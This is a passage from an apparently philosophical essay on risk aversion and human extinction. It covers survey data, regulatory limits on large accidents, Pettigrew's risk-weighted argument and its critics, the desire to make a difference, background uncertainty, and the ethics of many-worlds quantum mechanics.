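| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The answers to the basic question fit Parfit's prediction, but they do not show that people are indifferent to large death tolls. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so even someone who rates harm by the square of the death toll would assign 64% of the total harm to the first step. Someone judging by deaths alone would find the second step bigger only if they raised the death toll to a power above about 3.1.

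The other versions suggest that many people had not considered the future until prompted. The reminder more than doubled the British share. But unlike the basic question, it also stated that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, so some subjects may have changed their answer because they had doubted this. The version describing a wonderful future had the largest effect in every public sample, which suggests that most people's view of extinction depends on how good they expect the future to be.

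The main pattern held in the researchers' own replications with US and Oxford samples, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the US. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%, but they confirmed that most people consider extinction bad, as between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese subjects did. Americans nevertheless ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight priorities, below law and order and above transport.

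In another of their experiments, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the government's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, which corresponds to 1.6 billion expected deaths. Some subjects first answered the same question about a threat to a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was only 9.5%. This would fit with people finding it hard to grasp the scale of extinction without a smaller disaster for comparison. But these subjects ranked extinction no differently against healthcare, education and other concerns, so the lower figure may not have reflected a settled view.

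### Limits on large accidents

Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than about the same number of deaths in small ones. They limit how often an accident may kill a given number of people or more, and they lower the limit as the number rises. Under the Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances, for example, the chance per year of an accident that kills N or more people should stay below 1 in 1,000 divided by N². The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more.

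A rule based on expected deaths would divide by N instead of N². Under the Dutch guideline, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely, so the guideline allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from such accidents. It was not designed for threats to humanity, but applying it to 8.2 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1.5 in 10²³ a year, which is stricter than the 1 in 10²² that Kent reached by counting future generations.

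Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives large accidents no such extra weight. It multiplies expected deaths by a standard value for preventing one death, which the US Environmental Protection Agency put at about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. In a 2004 estimate of the cost of extinction, the American judge Richard Posner used $28 million, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of extinction. He multiplied it by a future population of 12 billion to get a total of $336 quadrillion.

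Evans and Verlander criticised limits like the Dutch one in 1997 by showing that they work like a minimax rule. Whether a site passes depends only on the death toll at which it comes closest to the limit, or exceeds it by most. Suppose a fuel depot has a yearly chance of 9 in a million of killing ten people and 9 in 100 million of killing 100. It passes, because both figures are just within the limits. A chlorine plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 11 in 100 million. Yet over a million years the depot would kill 99 people on average and the plant 11. The plant is still better if we square each death toll before averaging, at 1,100 against 1,800. A site can therefore fail even though someone strongly averse to catastrophes would consider it safer than a site that passes.

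When *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* was published, many proposals assumed that an accident's impact on society depends on the number of deaths raised to some power, usually above 1. In the paper, Slovic and colleagues object more broadly to any formula based only on the number of deaths, partly because accidents are also signals of future trouble. A single death at a new type of reactor may reveal a fault that every such reactor shares, while a bus crash that kills 30 people may reveal nothing new. If so, a regulator should estimate the later harm directly, since a formula based on the death toll would miss it in the first case and include later harm that doesn't exist in the second.

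### Why deaths together may do more damage

Large disasters can also overwhelm or destroy the institutions that would normally limit the damage. A hospital can treat ten burn victims a week for a year but not 520 in one night. Courts and insurers can compensate victims of an ordinary accident, but Rheinberger and Treich point out that courts would probably not be working after a large asteroid impact.

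Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, proposed another reason. They argued that disasters that kill many people at once reduce the population more over time than hazards that kill the same number over several years. Their simplest example is a population of 40, with ten people in each of four age groups. At each step, the oldest die, everyone else moves up one group, and each young adult has one child.

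If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population falls from 40 to 35 and then, because five children are never born, to 30. If a disease kills one young adult at each of five steps, the population also falls to 30, but more slowly. By the time the two populations are equal, the disaster has caused the loss of 20 more units of life, where a unit is one person alive for one step. In more detailed simulations, including one based on the US population in 2010, the disaster usually caused the greater loss. The effect was strongest when the victims were children or young adults. Bodemer and colleagues concluded that it is rational to fear such disasters more than the same number of deaths spread over time.

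But in the simple example, the whole difference comes from when people die. The disease's victims live ten more steps in total than the disaster's, and each step adds two units of life, one for the victim and one for the victim's child, which accounts for all 20 units. If the disaster were equally likely to strike at any of the five steps, its average loss would be the same as the disease's. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer later deaths to earlier ones, but not separate deaths to simultaneous ones.

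Many deaths at once do more lasting damage than the same number spread out if they leave a group too small to recover. For most of human history, people lived in groups of rarely more than 100, so one disaster could wipe out a whole group. This may be why, in a study by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero that the same paper cites, people's fear of a disaster rose with the number of deaths only up to about 100.

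Humanity as a whole faces the same danger. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) observes that humanity outlives its members only because they die at different times and the generations overlap. This is a very strong reason to avoid many deaths at once, even for someone who thinks every death is equally bad. It applies only where a disaster could leave too few people to recover, so it counts against option A but not against Sunstein's coin flip between 400 deaths and none.

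## Which quantity should vary less

We can't apply a preference for less spread until we say which quantity should vary less. So far, we have used the number of deaths among people now alive. We could instead use total welfare over all time, or the difference one's own choice makes, and these can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose the world faces two threats, a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies and a lottery that will kill 8,200 people, and a government can remove only one of them. Whichever it removes, 8,200 expected deaths remain. Exactly 8,200 people die if it removes the threat of extinction, but if it stops the lottery, either nobody dies or everyone does. A government that prefers a less variable death toll should therefore remove the threat of extinction.

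The answer changes if the government wants its own effect to be predictable. Stopping the lottery almost certainly saves 8,200 people, whereas removing the threat of extinction almost certainly saves nobody, because the disaster would probably never have happened.

A government that mainly wants total welfare to vary less may also have reason to stop the lottery. Suppose that humanity's future, if it has one, is equally likely to be extremely good or just as bad. Its average value is then zero, the same as having no future. Extinction would remove all the spread without changing the average, so this government would leave the threat of extinction in place.

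### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, developed this last possibility into an argument against longtermism. He imagined a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

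The model has four possible futures, and its unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. In the long happy future, a population of ten billion lives at that level for a billion years, which is worth 10¹⁹. The long miserable future lasts just as long and is worth −10¹⁹. The middling future is either long and mediocre or happy but shorter. In the fourth, humanity dies out within a century. The table shows how much each future contributes to the value of doing nothing, first by expected utility and then by risk-weighted expected utility, Buchak's rule for giving worse outcomes extra weight.

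| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution with r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 0.32 trillion |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 0.1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |
| Total | | | about 99 trillion | about −1.1 trillion |

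A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation does the reverse. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand" in words, but his formulas use one in 100,000, and only that figure fits his results.)

Under expected utility theory, the donor should give to the Happy Future Fund. The gift raises the probability of the long happy future by about one in 10 billion and the probability of the miserable one by only one in a trillion. The expected net gain is about a billion years of very happy life. Saving a hundred young children with the same money would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

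Now suppose the donor uses the risk function r(x) = x^1.5, which is moderately cautious. The donor would value an even chance of creating 100 happy lives as highly as creating 35 for certain, and the function is well within the limit Buchak thinks reasonable. But the last column of the table now has a negative total. The miserable future can happen only through survival, and the donor would rather rule that future out. Giving to the Happy Future Fund makes things worse by about 9 million units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation makes them better by about the same amount. The ranking changes once the exponent is above about 1.41.

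The result depends more on giving the best future less weight than on giving the worst future more. With an exponent of 1.5, the weight of the miserable future rises by only half, while the weight of the long happy future falls to about 1/300 of its probability. That fall would reverse the ranking even without the rise, which is too small to reverse it alone.

Pettigrew changed the probability of extinction and the size of the donor's effect, and found that the Quiet End Foundation still came out ahead for every exponent he tried from 1.5 upwards. The ranking is much more sensitive to the probability of the long happy future. If that future is always 100 times as likely as the miserable one, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 favours extinction only if the happy future's probability is below about 1 in 10,000. A donor who gives the happy future a 1% chance wants to prevent extinction at any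 exponent up to 2, and one who gives it a 5% chance still wants to at 2.5, near Buchak's limit.

The donor's choice also depends on the values assigned to the futures. Pettigrew considers the possibility that art, science and philosophy add to the value of a happy future and that a miserable future contains nothing comparably bad. If these goods made the long happy future about three times as valuable, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 would go back to the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, that future would have to be about nine times as valuable.

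Pettigrew admits he doesn't know what to conclude, and he does not urge anyone to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to see the result as a reason to reject one of the longtermist's premises.

### Other ways to prevent a miserable future

The donor in the model can make the miserable future less likely only by making extinction more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that a donor could work directly against the things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. However averse to risk we are, it is better to turn a miserable future into a good or middling one than into no future at all.

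The model's own numbers support them. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by about one in a trillion. If a different charity moved the same probability from the miserable future to the middling one, the gain would be about 15 million units instead of 9 million, because the gift would not also reduce the chance of the better futures. The charity would need to reduce the risk of a miserable future by only about a hundred-thousandth of its present size.

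Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity could end quietly. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that this would require everyone to take part and no accidental births. More realistic routes include nuclear or biological war, severe climate change and advanced AI, but each could instead leave survivors in a much worse world. Trying to end humanity could therefore make the miserable future more likely.

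This is the most convincing reply to the practical conclusion, and even a very risk-averse donor can accept it. But it does not defend longtermists who want only to prevent extinction. In Pettigrew's model, a risk-averse donor should still do nothing rather than give to the Happy Future Fund.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found a strange feature of risk-weighting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilizations on two planets both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each. With r(x) = x², letting one civilization continue is worth −2, so extinction, at zero, is slightly better. Humanity can die out now or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilization on the other planet before dying out.

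With risk aversion, dying out now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though someone who thinks the gamble is unacceptable on one planet should want the chance to prevent it on the other. Waiting is worth less because it adds a middle outcome in which both planets are empty. This cuts the weight of the other planet's utopia from 0.49 to 0.12, but the weight of its dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. A person who mainly wanted to prevent suffering would wait, so aversion to risk is different from a concern about suffering, even though both can favour extinction.

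### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew has a second argument, which applies even to donors who are neutral about risk. He describes eight climbers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to go on or turn back and has no time to ask the others. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad falling would be, but three are cautious and would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone whose choice might harm a group should give extra weight to the more cautious attitudes within it. Most people are risk averse and future people probably will be too, so perhaps everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf.

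His principle is a milder version of Buchak's Risk Principle, which he thinks gives too much power to the most cautious people. For example, he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people would refuse the risk, as long as it gives those people's caution extra weight.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case more simply. The leader may have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitude to risk. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient generally is.

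They add that future people's attitudes to risk can depend on what we choose. In their example, you can have a child in your twenties who will grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or you can wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and will certainly have a satisfactory life. The rule implies that whichever you choose, you should have chosen the other, because the cautious child's attitude favors waiting and the risk-loving child's attitude favors not waiting.

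Pettigrew anticipated part of this difficulty and proposed that if every population we might affect would be cautious enough to reject a gamble, we should reject it for them. In his model, that would require every possible population to have a combined exponent above about 1.41. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold, and evidence that most people today dislike risk does not show that it would.

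Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises a deeper problem. One can apply a group's risk attitude to each person's own prospects and then add up the results, or apply it to everyone's total welfare in each outcome. Pettigrew's argument uses the total.

The difference matters in a lottery with 100 tickets, simplified here from cases that both papers discuss. The numbers are units of welfare.

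| Ticket drawn | Policy 1: Ann | Policy 1: Ben | Policy 2: Ann | Policy 2: Ben | Total under either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Ann and Ben both use r(x) = x², they both prefer policy 1. Ann values policy 1 at 1 and policy 2 at about 0.98, and Ben values them at 0.001 and 0.0004. But the totals are the same whichever ticket comes up, so a planner who looks only at the total is indifferent between the policies.

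Mogensen argues that if we defer to people's attitudes out of respect for them, we should choose policy 1 and so apply their attitudes to their own prospects. That method fails for decisions about extinction, because a person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others. We could set a nonexistent person's welfare at zero, but Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the claim that logic has a temperature. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but then the method gives little guidance about the distant future. He also tests a more complicated rule that evaluates each possible population separately, and finds that it can rate a gamble as worse merely because one outcome contains an extra person with a life worth living.

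Pettigrew replies that a planner needs to justify only the attitude to risk, and he supports this with an example in *Utilitarianism and risk*. Suppose two cautious people would each rather have 2 units of welfare for certain than an even chance of 5 or nothing. If the gamble always gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other, the total is 5, compared with 4 from the safe option, so a utilitarian chooses the gamble whatever their attitude to risk.

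Mogensen answers that a shared attitude to risk does not help to justify policy 2. Both policies have the same total on every ticket, so the planner would be indifferent between them under any attitude to risk, and Ann and Ben's caution does not affect the decision. This seems right, and it seriously weakens the claim that respect for cautious people obliges everyone to favour extinction. But it does not undermine the first argument, because a risk-averse donor who cares about total welfare may just be applying their own attitude to risk. For that donor, the conclusion depends on the long happy future being very unlikely, the miserable future being about as bad as the happy one is good, and there being no better way to prevent misery than to prevent the future.

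### The wish to make a difference

Donors often cite risk aversion as a reason to fund a health charity rather than extinction prevention, because the health charity is more likely to achieve something. Aversion to catastrophe favors the opposite choice. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* therefore separates aversion to the worst states of the world from aversion to making no difference.

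*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Evie, who has $1,000 to donate. She believes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but her money might have only one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing it. She prefers a health programme because it will probably do some good. Her choice makes sense if she wants less variation in what she achieves, but it doesn't reduce the variation in how the world turns out.

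Greaves and colleagues argue that this preference conflicts with benevolence, the wish that the world should go better. Suppose the number of people who survive a disaster depends on a coin toss. If you do nothing, ten people will survive on heads and nobody will on tails. Plan 1 saves ten more people either way. Plan 2 saves no additional people on heads and 21 more on tails. The table shows how many people survive.

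| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Plan 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Plan 2 | 10 | 21 |

Plan 1 gives an even chance of 10 or 20 survivors, and plan 2 gives an even chance of 10 or 21, so plan 2 is better by stochastic dominance. But someone who is averse to making no difference may choose plan 1, because it guarantees that they save ten people.

The problem is worse in groups. In another of their cases, with the numbers here multiplied by 100, Rio and Renzo each choose between two programmes. The safe one saves 200 lives but also does harm as bad as losing 10 lives. The risky one has an even chance of saving 400 lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Each prefers a certain gain equivalent to saving 190 lives, so each chooses the safe programme. Together they achieve the equivalent of 380 lives saved, but they would certainly have saved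 400 if both had chosen the risky programme.

The result is worse for the world however things turn out. Talking to each other would not change it, because even if Rio knows that Renzo will take the risk, Rio still has to choose between 190 for certain and a coin flip. To avoid this result, they would have to stop measuring their own contributions separately. But if both chose the risky programme, the one who saved nobody would still wish, judging by their own contribution, that they had both played safe.

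Greaves and colleagues do not conclude that it is always wrong to want to make a difference. People may want their lives to have meaning, and a life spent on a project that achieves nothing may seem to have less of it. But they describe Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon wants above all to make a big difference, he will hope that it is severe, even though 13 more people would die. A private donor may have some excuse for caring about personal achievement, but a government has much less, because its citizens need protection more than they need it to have a satisfying record.

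### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Stochastic dominance is hard to reject, but it seems too weak to settle most choices. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving ten. Neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save ten people but the sure option is more likely to save at least one. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) showed that one such option can dominate another if you care about the total value in the world and are uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains.

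Suppose you do not know how much value, measured in lives, exists elsewhere. Your uncertainty is symmetrical around some middle figure, and the probability that the true amount is more than a given distance from that figure falls by about 63% for every 10 lives added to the distance. The amount is also independent of your choice. The table shows the chance that the total, including the lives you save, reaches various levels.

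| Total value | One life for certain | Even chance of ten lives |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 below the middle | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| At least the middle | 54.8% | 65.8% |
| At least 20 above the middle | 7.5% | 12.6% |

The gamble also has a better chance of reaching every other level, so it now dominates. One extra life brings the total up to a given level only if the rest of the world falls short of it by one life or less, while ten extra lives do so if it falls short by up to ten. When the uncertainty is wide enough, a shortfall of up to ten lives is nearly ten times as likely as one of up to a single life, so even half the chance of the larger shortfall is greater than the full chance of the smaller one.

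Tarsney proves that when there is enough background uncertainty of a suitable kind, an option with a higher expected value dominates one with a lower expected value. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, however, extreme values become unlikely so quickly that the sure option keeps a small advantage at very low levels of total value, and the gamble never quite dominates.

The result greatly limits risk aversion about total value. Buchak's theory never ranks a stochastically dominated option first, so a cautious person who includes the rest of the world in the calculation must take the gamble, whatever their risk function. The same can happen in Pettigrew's model if the donor's uncertainty has the same shape but a much larger scale. If the 63% fall occurs over more than about 2 × 10¹⁸ units (roughly a fifth of the value of the long happy future) instead of 10, giving to the Happy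 Future Fund dominates both alternatives, and risk aversion no longer supports giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

If only present lives count, A and B have the same expected deaths, so neither can dominate the other and background uncertainty cannot settle the original choice between them. But it does limit how many extra expected deaths one can accept to avoid spread. If the 63% fall takes 100 billion lives, A dominates B once B would kill more than about 8,550 people instead of 8,200. A planner who applies r(x) = x² to the death toll alone would still accept B with up to 16,400 deaths.

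Tarsney defends the claim that lives in a distant galaxy should affect which people we save here, though he accepts that it looks implausible at first. His argument applies only to people who care about the total. Someone who cares about the number of deaths a decision causes, or about making a difference, can ignore the rest of the world and remain as risk averse as before.

Background uncertainty does not require even people who care about the total to accept every tiny chance of an enormous reward. Suppose Evie's safe option would save one life for certain. With uncertainty of the shape in the example, a chance p of saving any number of people, however large, can dominate only if the scale of the uncertainty is at least 1/p lives. For her chance of one in a trillion trillion, that is 10²⁴ lives. If her uncertainty is smaller, stochastic dominance permits either option. This limit is more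 natural than a fixed threshold, because she can decline the long shot without treating its probability as zero. But whether she can decline then depends on how many lives she thinks the rest of the universe might contain.

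## Whether it matters if all the branches are real

If a gamble with everyone's life turns out well, we normally think the disaster was only a possibility and nobody died. But if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, then for some gambles the disaster still happens in another branch, to people as real as we are. A small chance of losing everyone then looks more like the certain loss of a small part of reality.

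Quantum mechanics describes an unmeasured particle as being in several states at once. Taken literally, its equations imply that a device measuring the particle ends up in several states too, as does anyone who reads the device. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s that this is what happens. In this view, now called the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own *quantum branch*. The branches almost immediately stop affecting each other, so the people in each one see a single result. Each branch has a *weight*, which equals the probability that physicists ordinarily calculate for its result using the Born rule. *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports that many-worlds is among the three most popular interpretations in surveys of experts.

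*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes vacuum decay, a quantum event that could kill everyone. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a random fluctuation could start a bubble of lower-energy space, which would grow at the speed of light and almost certainly kill everyone it reached, without warning. Suppose this has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, which makes it a version of option A. On the many-worlds interpretation, everyone dies in a millionth of the quantum branches, measured by weight, and nobody dies in the rest. The weighted total is 8,200 deaths, with no uncertainty.

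A person who dislikes uncertainty about this total therefore has no reason to prefer option B, the lottery that kills 8,200 people. But B has the same death toll in every quantum branch, so disliking differences between branches is a reason to prefer it.

### Weights as probabilities

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rational people who believe in many worlds should treat branch weights exactly like probabilities. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) turned this argument into a rigorous proof that relies mainly on symmetry.

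Suppose a measurement has two results of equal weight, "up" and "down", and a machine will save a life on one of them. If someone later erases the record of the result, saving the life on "up" leads to the same physical state as saving it on "down". Anyone who does not care about the record should therefore be indifferent between the two. Now suppose "up" has a weight of one third and "down" two thirds. A further measurement that nobody cares about can split "down" into two quantum branches of one third each. "Down" then has two of the three equal branches, so it should count twice as much as "up".

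Wallace objects to counting every quantum branch equally, which might seem fairer because the people in each are equally real. He argues that quantum mechanics does not provide a definite number of branches. Even if it did, counting them would lead to strange results. Suppose a measurement has two possible results and one of them kills everyone, so half of the branches are lost. If the survivors then make ten more two-result measurements in a laboratory, 1,024 branches have survivors and one does not. The share lost has fallen from a half to 1 in 1,025, although the measurements helped nobody.

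Counting worlds would also make later events matter more. *Ethics in Many Worlds* imagines that the number of worlds grows tenfold every day. Two hours at a spa in ten days would then be far better than five hours today, because ten billion copies of the visitor would enjoy them. The essay takes this possibility seriously, but accepts that it probably disappears if the total weight of the worlds stays constant.

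The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends the weights differently. In her view, someone who knows that every result will occur has nothing to be uncertain about but must still decide how much to care about each quantum branch, and the weight measures that care. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, she grants that caring about the number of one's successors does not seem unreasonable at first.

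On both accounts, believing in many worlds leaves most choices unchanged. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Wallace said that if many-worlds is true, it has always been true, so people who followed quantum probabilities were following branch weights all along. Someone who thinks harm grows faster than the death toll can still prefer B for that reason. Buchak's theory, which counts worse outcomes more heavily, conflicts with Wallace's proof. But the proof assumes that a person's later selves will not want to overturn earlier plans, and Buchak's followers already reject a general requirement of this kind.

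Critics doubt that principles of rationality can justify the weights given to branches. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) points out that we usually recommend such principles because they make success more likely. Someone who is still trying to explain what "likely" means can't give that reason, and some quantum branches will always contain people who ignore all good advice and do well. Wallace's partial answer is that nobody has proved that we should follow ordinary probabilities in a single world either. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) still lists justifying the weights among the main difficulties for many-worlds.

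### Fairness between quantum branches

In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) argues that if all the quantum branches are real, choosing between gambles is like dividing benefits and burdens among a group of people. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose the other leg or die. He would accept, but then he learns that the clinic will copy his whole body, take the leg it needs from the copy, and leave the copy to wake up legless in another ward. He is now much less happy about the operation, and he would feel no better if the other ward were in a quantum branch with a very low weight.

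Price explains the difference by arguing that we ignore unlikely victims because they will probably never exist. Before an ordinary operation, a patient gives little thought to the version of himself who wakes up without legs, but on the many-worlds interpretation that person will certainly exist. Greaves replies that problems of fairness involve different people, whereas everyone affected by a quantum gamble is a future version of the person who chooses. Price answers that people can care about what happens whether or not it happens to them. His answer is convincing when the whole world is at risk, because nearly all the victims would be other people.

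But fairness gives little support to option B. Suppose a quantum device chooses the 8,200 people who die under B. Each person then dies in a millionth of the quantum branches by weight, as in A. The future versions of each person do equally well under both options, and the options differ only in whether the deaths fall in the same branches. Fairness therefore favours B only if a whole branch can have a claim to fair treatment, beyond the claims of the people in it. If the choice depended on something already settled, such as a printed list, the same 8,200 people would die in every branch, and A would be fairer.

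Wallace also thinks his theory can accommodate much of Price's concern. Someone who thinks it worse to harm a real person in a small quantum branch than to run a small risk of harm can give the harm a larger negative value. Wallace says he isn't inclined to do this himself. But his axioms rule out the view that no benefit can justify terrible suffering in any quantum branch, however low its weight. That view has the same fault as maximin, since almost anything we do goes terribly wrong in some quantum branch.

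The philosopher David Pearce recommends driving "ultracautiously" to minimize the number of quantum branches in which the driver injures somebody. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, replies that we should reduce expected suffering as far as possible whether there is one world or many. He adds that every unlikely accident already happens somewhere in a large enough universe, so if that fact doesn't change how someone drives, many-worlds gives them little reason to change either.

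The many-worlds interpretation makes it harder to ignore very small probabilities. Someone who ignores a tiny chance of disaster can normally say that it almost certainly won't happen, but a believer in many worlds has to say that it will happen in some branches and that their low weight makes it unimportant. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) accepts that we can ignore extremely unlikely futures when rolling a quantum die, but warns that their existence may still raise moral problems.

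Averaging also has a problem with such futures. *One world versus many* (2009) considers quantum branches with weights of 1/2ⁿ and values of −3ⁿ, for all whole numbers n above some starting point. Each branch contributes −1.5ⁿ to the average, so the contributions grow in size without limit and the average has no finite value. This is a serious problem, but the St Petersburg game creates a similar one for expected value in a single world.

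### Chance and unknown facts

Many risks to humanity do not depend on quantum chance. Suppose a machine will kill everyone if six particular digits of π, which nobody has calculated, are all zeros. A reasonable person would put the chance at one in a million. But the digits of π are the same in every quantum branch, so the machine kills everyone in all of them or in none.

The danger from particle colliders is partly like this. Whether dangerous strangelets can exist is presumably a fixed fact about nature, as Calogero's distinction between ignorance and chance implies. If they can exist and form easily, a collider will destroy the Earth in almost every quantum branch in which it runs, and if they can't exist, it will do so in none. In a mixed case, there might be a 1% chance that dangerous strangelets can exist and, if they can, a 1-in-10,000 chance that the collider makes one. The overall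 risk is again one in a million.

| Source of a one-in-a-million risk | What happens across the quantum branches, by weight | Chance that humanity survives in some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum chance, as in vacuum decay | A millionth are lost | 100% |
| An unknown fact, as with the digits of π | Probably none are lost, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all are | 99.9999% |
| Both, as in the mixed case | Probably none are lost, but there is a 1% chance that one in 10,000 are | 100% |

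All three risks have 8,200 expected deaths, so someone who counts only expected deaths can ignore the difference. But only the first is a certain small loss.

In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of risk we face. Wallace told Wiblin in their interview that quantum branches come to differ mainly through laboratory experiments, natural processes that magnify a quantum event, and chaotic systems such as the weather. A cosmic ray, for example, may cause a cancer in one quantum branch and not in another. He thinks a person's considered decisions mostly do not vary in this way. He also said that physicists do not know whether the electron's charge is the same everywhere or differs between quantum branches.

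The word "world" can mean either a quantum branch or a possibility that we cannot yet rule out, so the two are easy to confuse. When people who discuss AI risk talk about worlds in which advanced AI is easy or hard to make safe, as they sometimes do, they usually mean possibilities. If making AI safe is too hard for us, it may be too hard in nearly every quantum branch that starts from the present.

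### Deciding by a quantum coin

Quantum chance can make people in different branches respond differently to the same fixed fact, though it cannot change the fact itself. Some people have therefore proposed using quantum devices to make major decisions, so that humanity does not make the same mistake in every branch.

Suppose that a government must decide whether to fund more AI research. It thinks that one option carries a 98% risk of catastrophe and the other is safe, and that funding and refusing are equally likely to be the dangerous option. Suppose also that all the unknown facts that determine the outcome are the same in every quantum branch. If the government makes the same decision everywhere, there is a 49% chance that humanity is lost everywhere and a 51% chance that it survives everywhere. If the government decides by a quantum coin toss, it takes the safe option in half of the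 branches by weight, whichever option that is.

| | Same decision everywhere | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of catastrophe | 49% | 49% |
| Chance that humanity survives in at least half of the quantum branches, by weight | 51% | 100% |
| Chance that humanity is lost in at least half of them, by weight | 49% | 98% |

The coin raises the chance that some quantum branch survives from about even to certain, but it doesn't improve anyone's own chance of survival. It only makes the share of branches lost more predictable. In the terms used for death tolls, making the same decision in every branch is a mean-preserving spread of using the coin. People averse to spread in this share should therefore like the coin. But people who want the branches to fare equally should dislike it, since it almost guarantees that half will be lost and half will survive.

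Supporters of the coin could compare humanity to a family held hostage. A relative might care about whether anyone survives, as well as how many do. That is understandable, but if it is good in itself that humanity survives somewhere, it may be just as bad in itself that humanity dies out somewhere, and the coin makes both outcomes far more likely.

The coin also prevents the government from using what it knows. If there were a 60% chance that funding was the dangerous option, refusing would bring a 39% risk of catastrophe, whereas the coin would still bring 49%. That is a large increase in risk for a guarantee that may add very little. Chance already affects the weather, and probably which children are born, so the government may well decide differently in some quantum branches without a coin. Such small differences might not be enough to change a decision with strong causes, but even then,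 the coin doesn't help someone who wants to give as many people as possible the best chance of living.

### Survivors elsewhere

Some people find many worlds more comforting. They reason that if vacuum decay killed everyone at once and without pain, nobody would suffer or grieve, and people just like the victims would carry on in other quantum branches, so it is hard to say who would be worse off. Some believers in many worlds, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, go further and think that we should always expect to survive an event like this, because nobody can experience a quantum branch in which they are dead. Others, including Wallace, see no reason to treat death differently from any other outcome. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that people who hold Wallace's view must accept stronger claims about personal identity or objective value than they usually want to make.

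Even if Tegmark is right about what we should expect to experience, it does not follow that extinction matters less. People in the surviving branches would have lived anyway, and they do not gain the years that the victims lose. If lives are counted by the weight of their branches, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of vacuum decay would save 8,200 lives, plus a millionth of the later lives that depend on humanity's survival. An ordinary expected-value calculation for a single world gives the same amounts.

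The comforting argument would also excuse acts that are plainly wrong, such as using a quantum device to decide whether to kill a sleeping hermit painlessly, because the hermit would survive in some branches. The argument does not favour option A over option B either. If a quantum lottery picks the 8,200 victims, each of them survives in nearly all the other branches, so by the same reasoning their deaths would matter less too.

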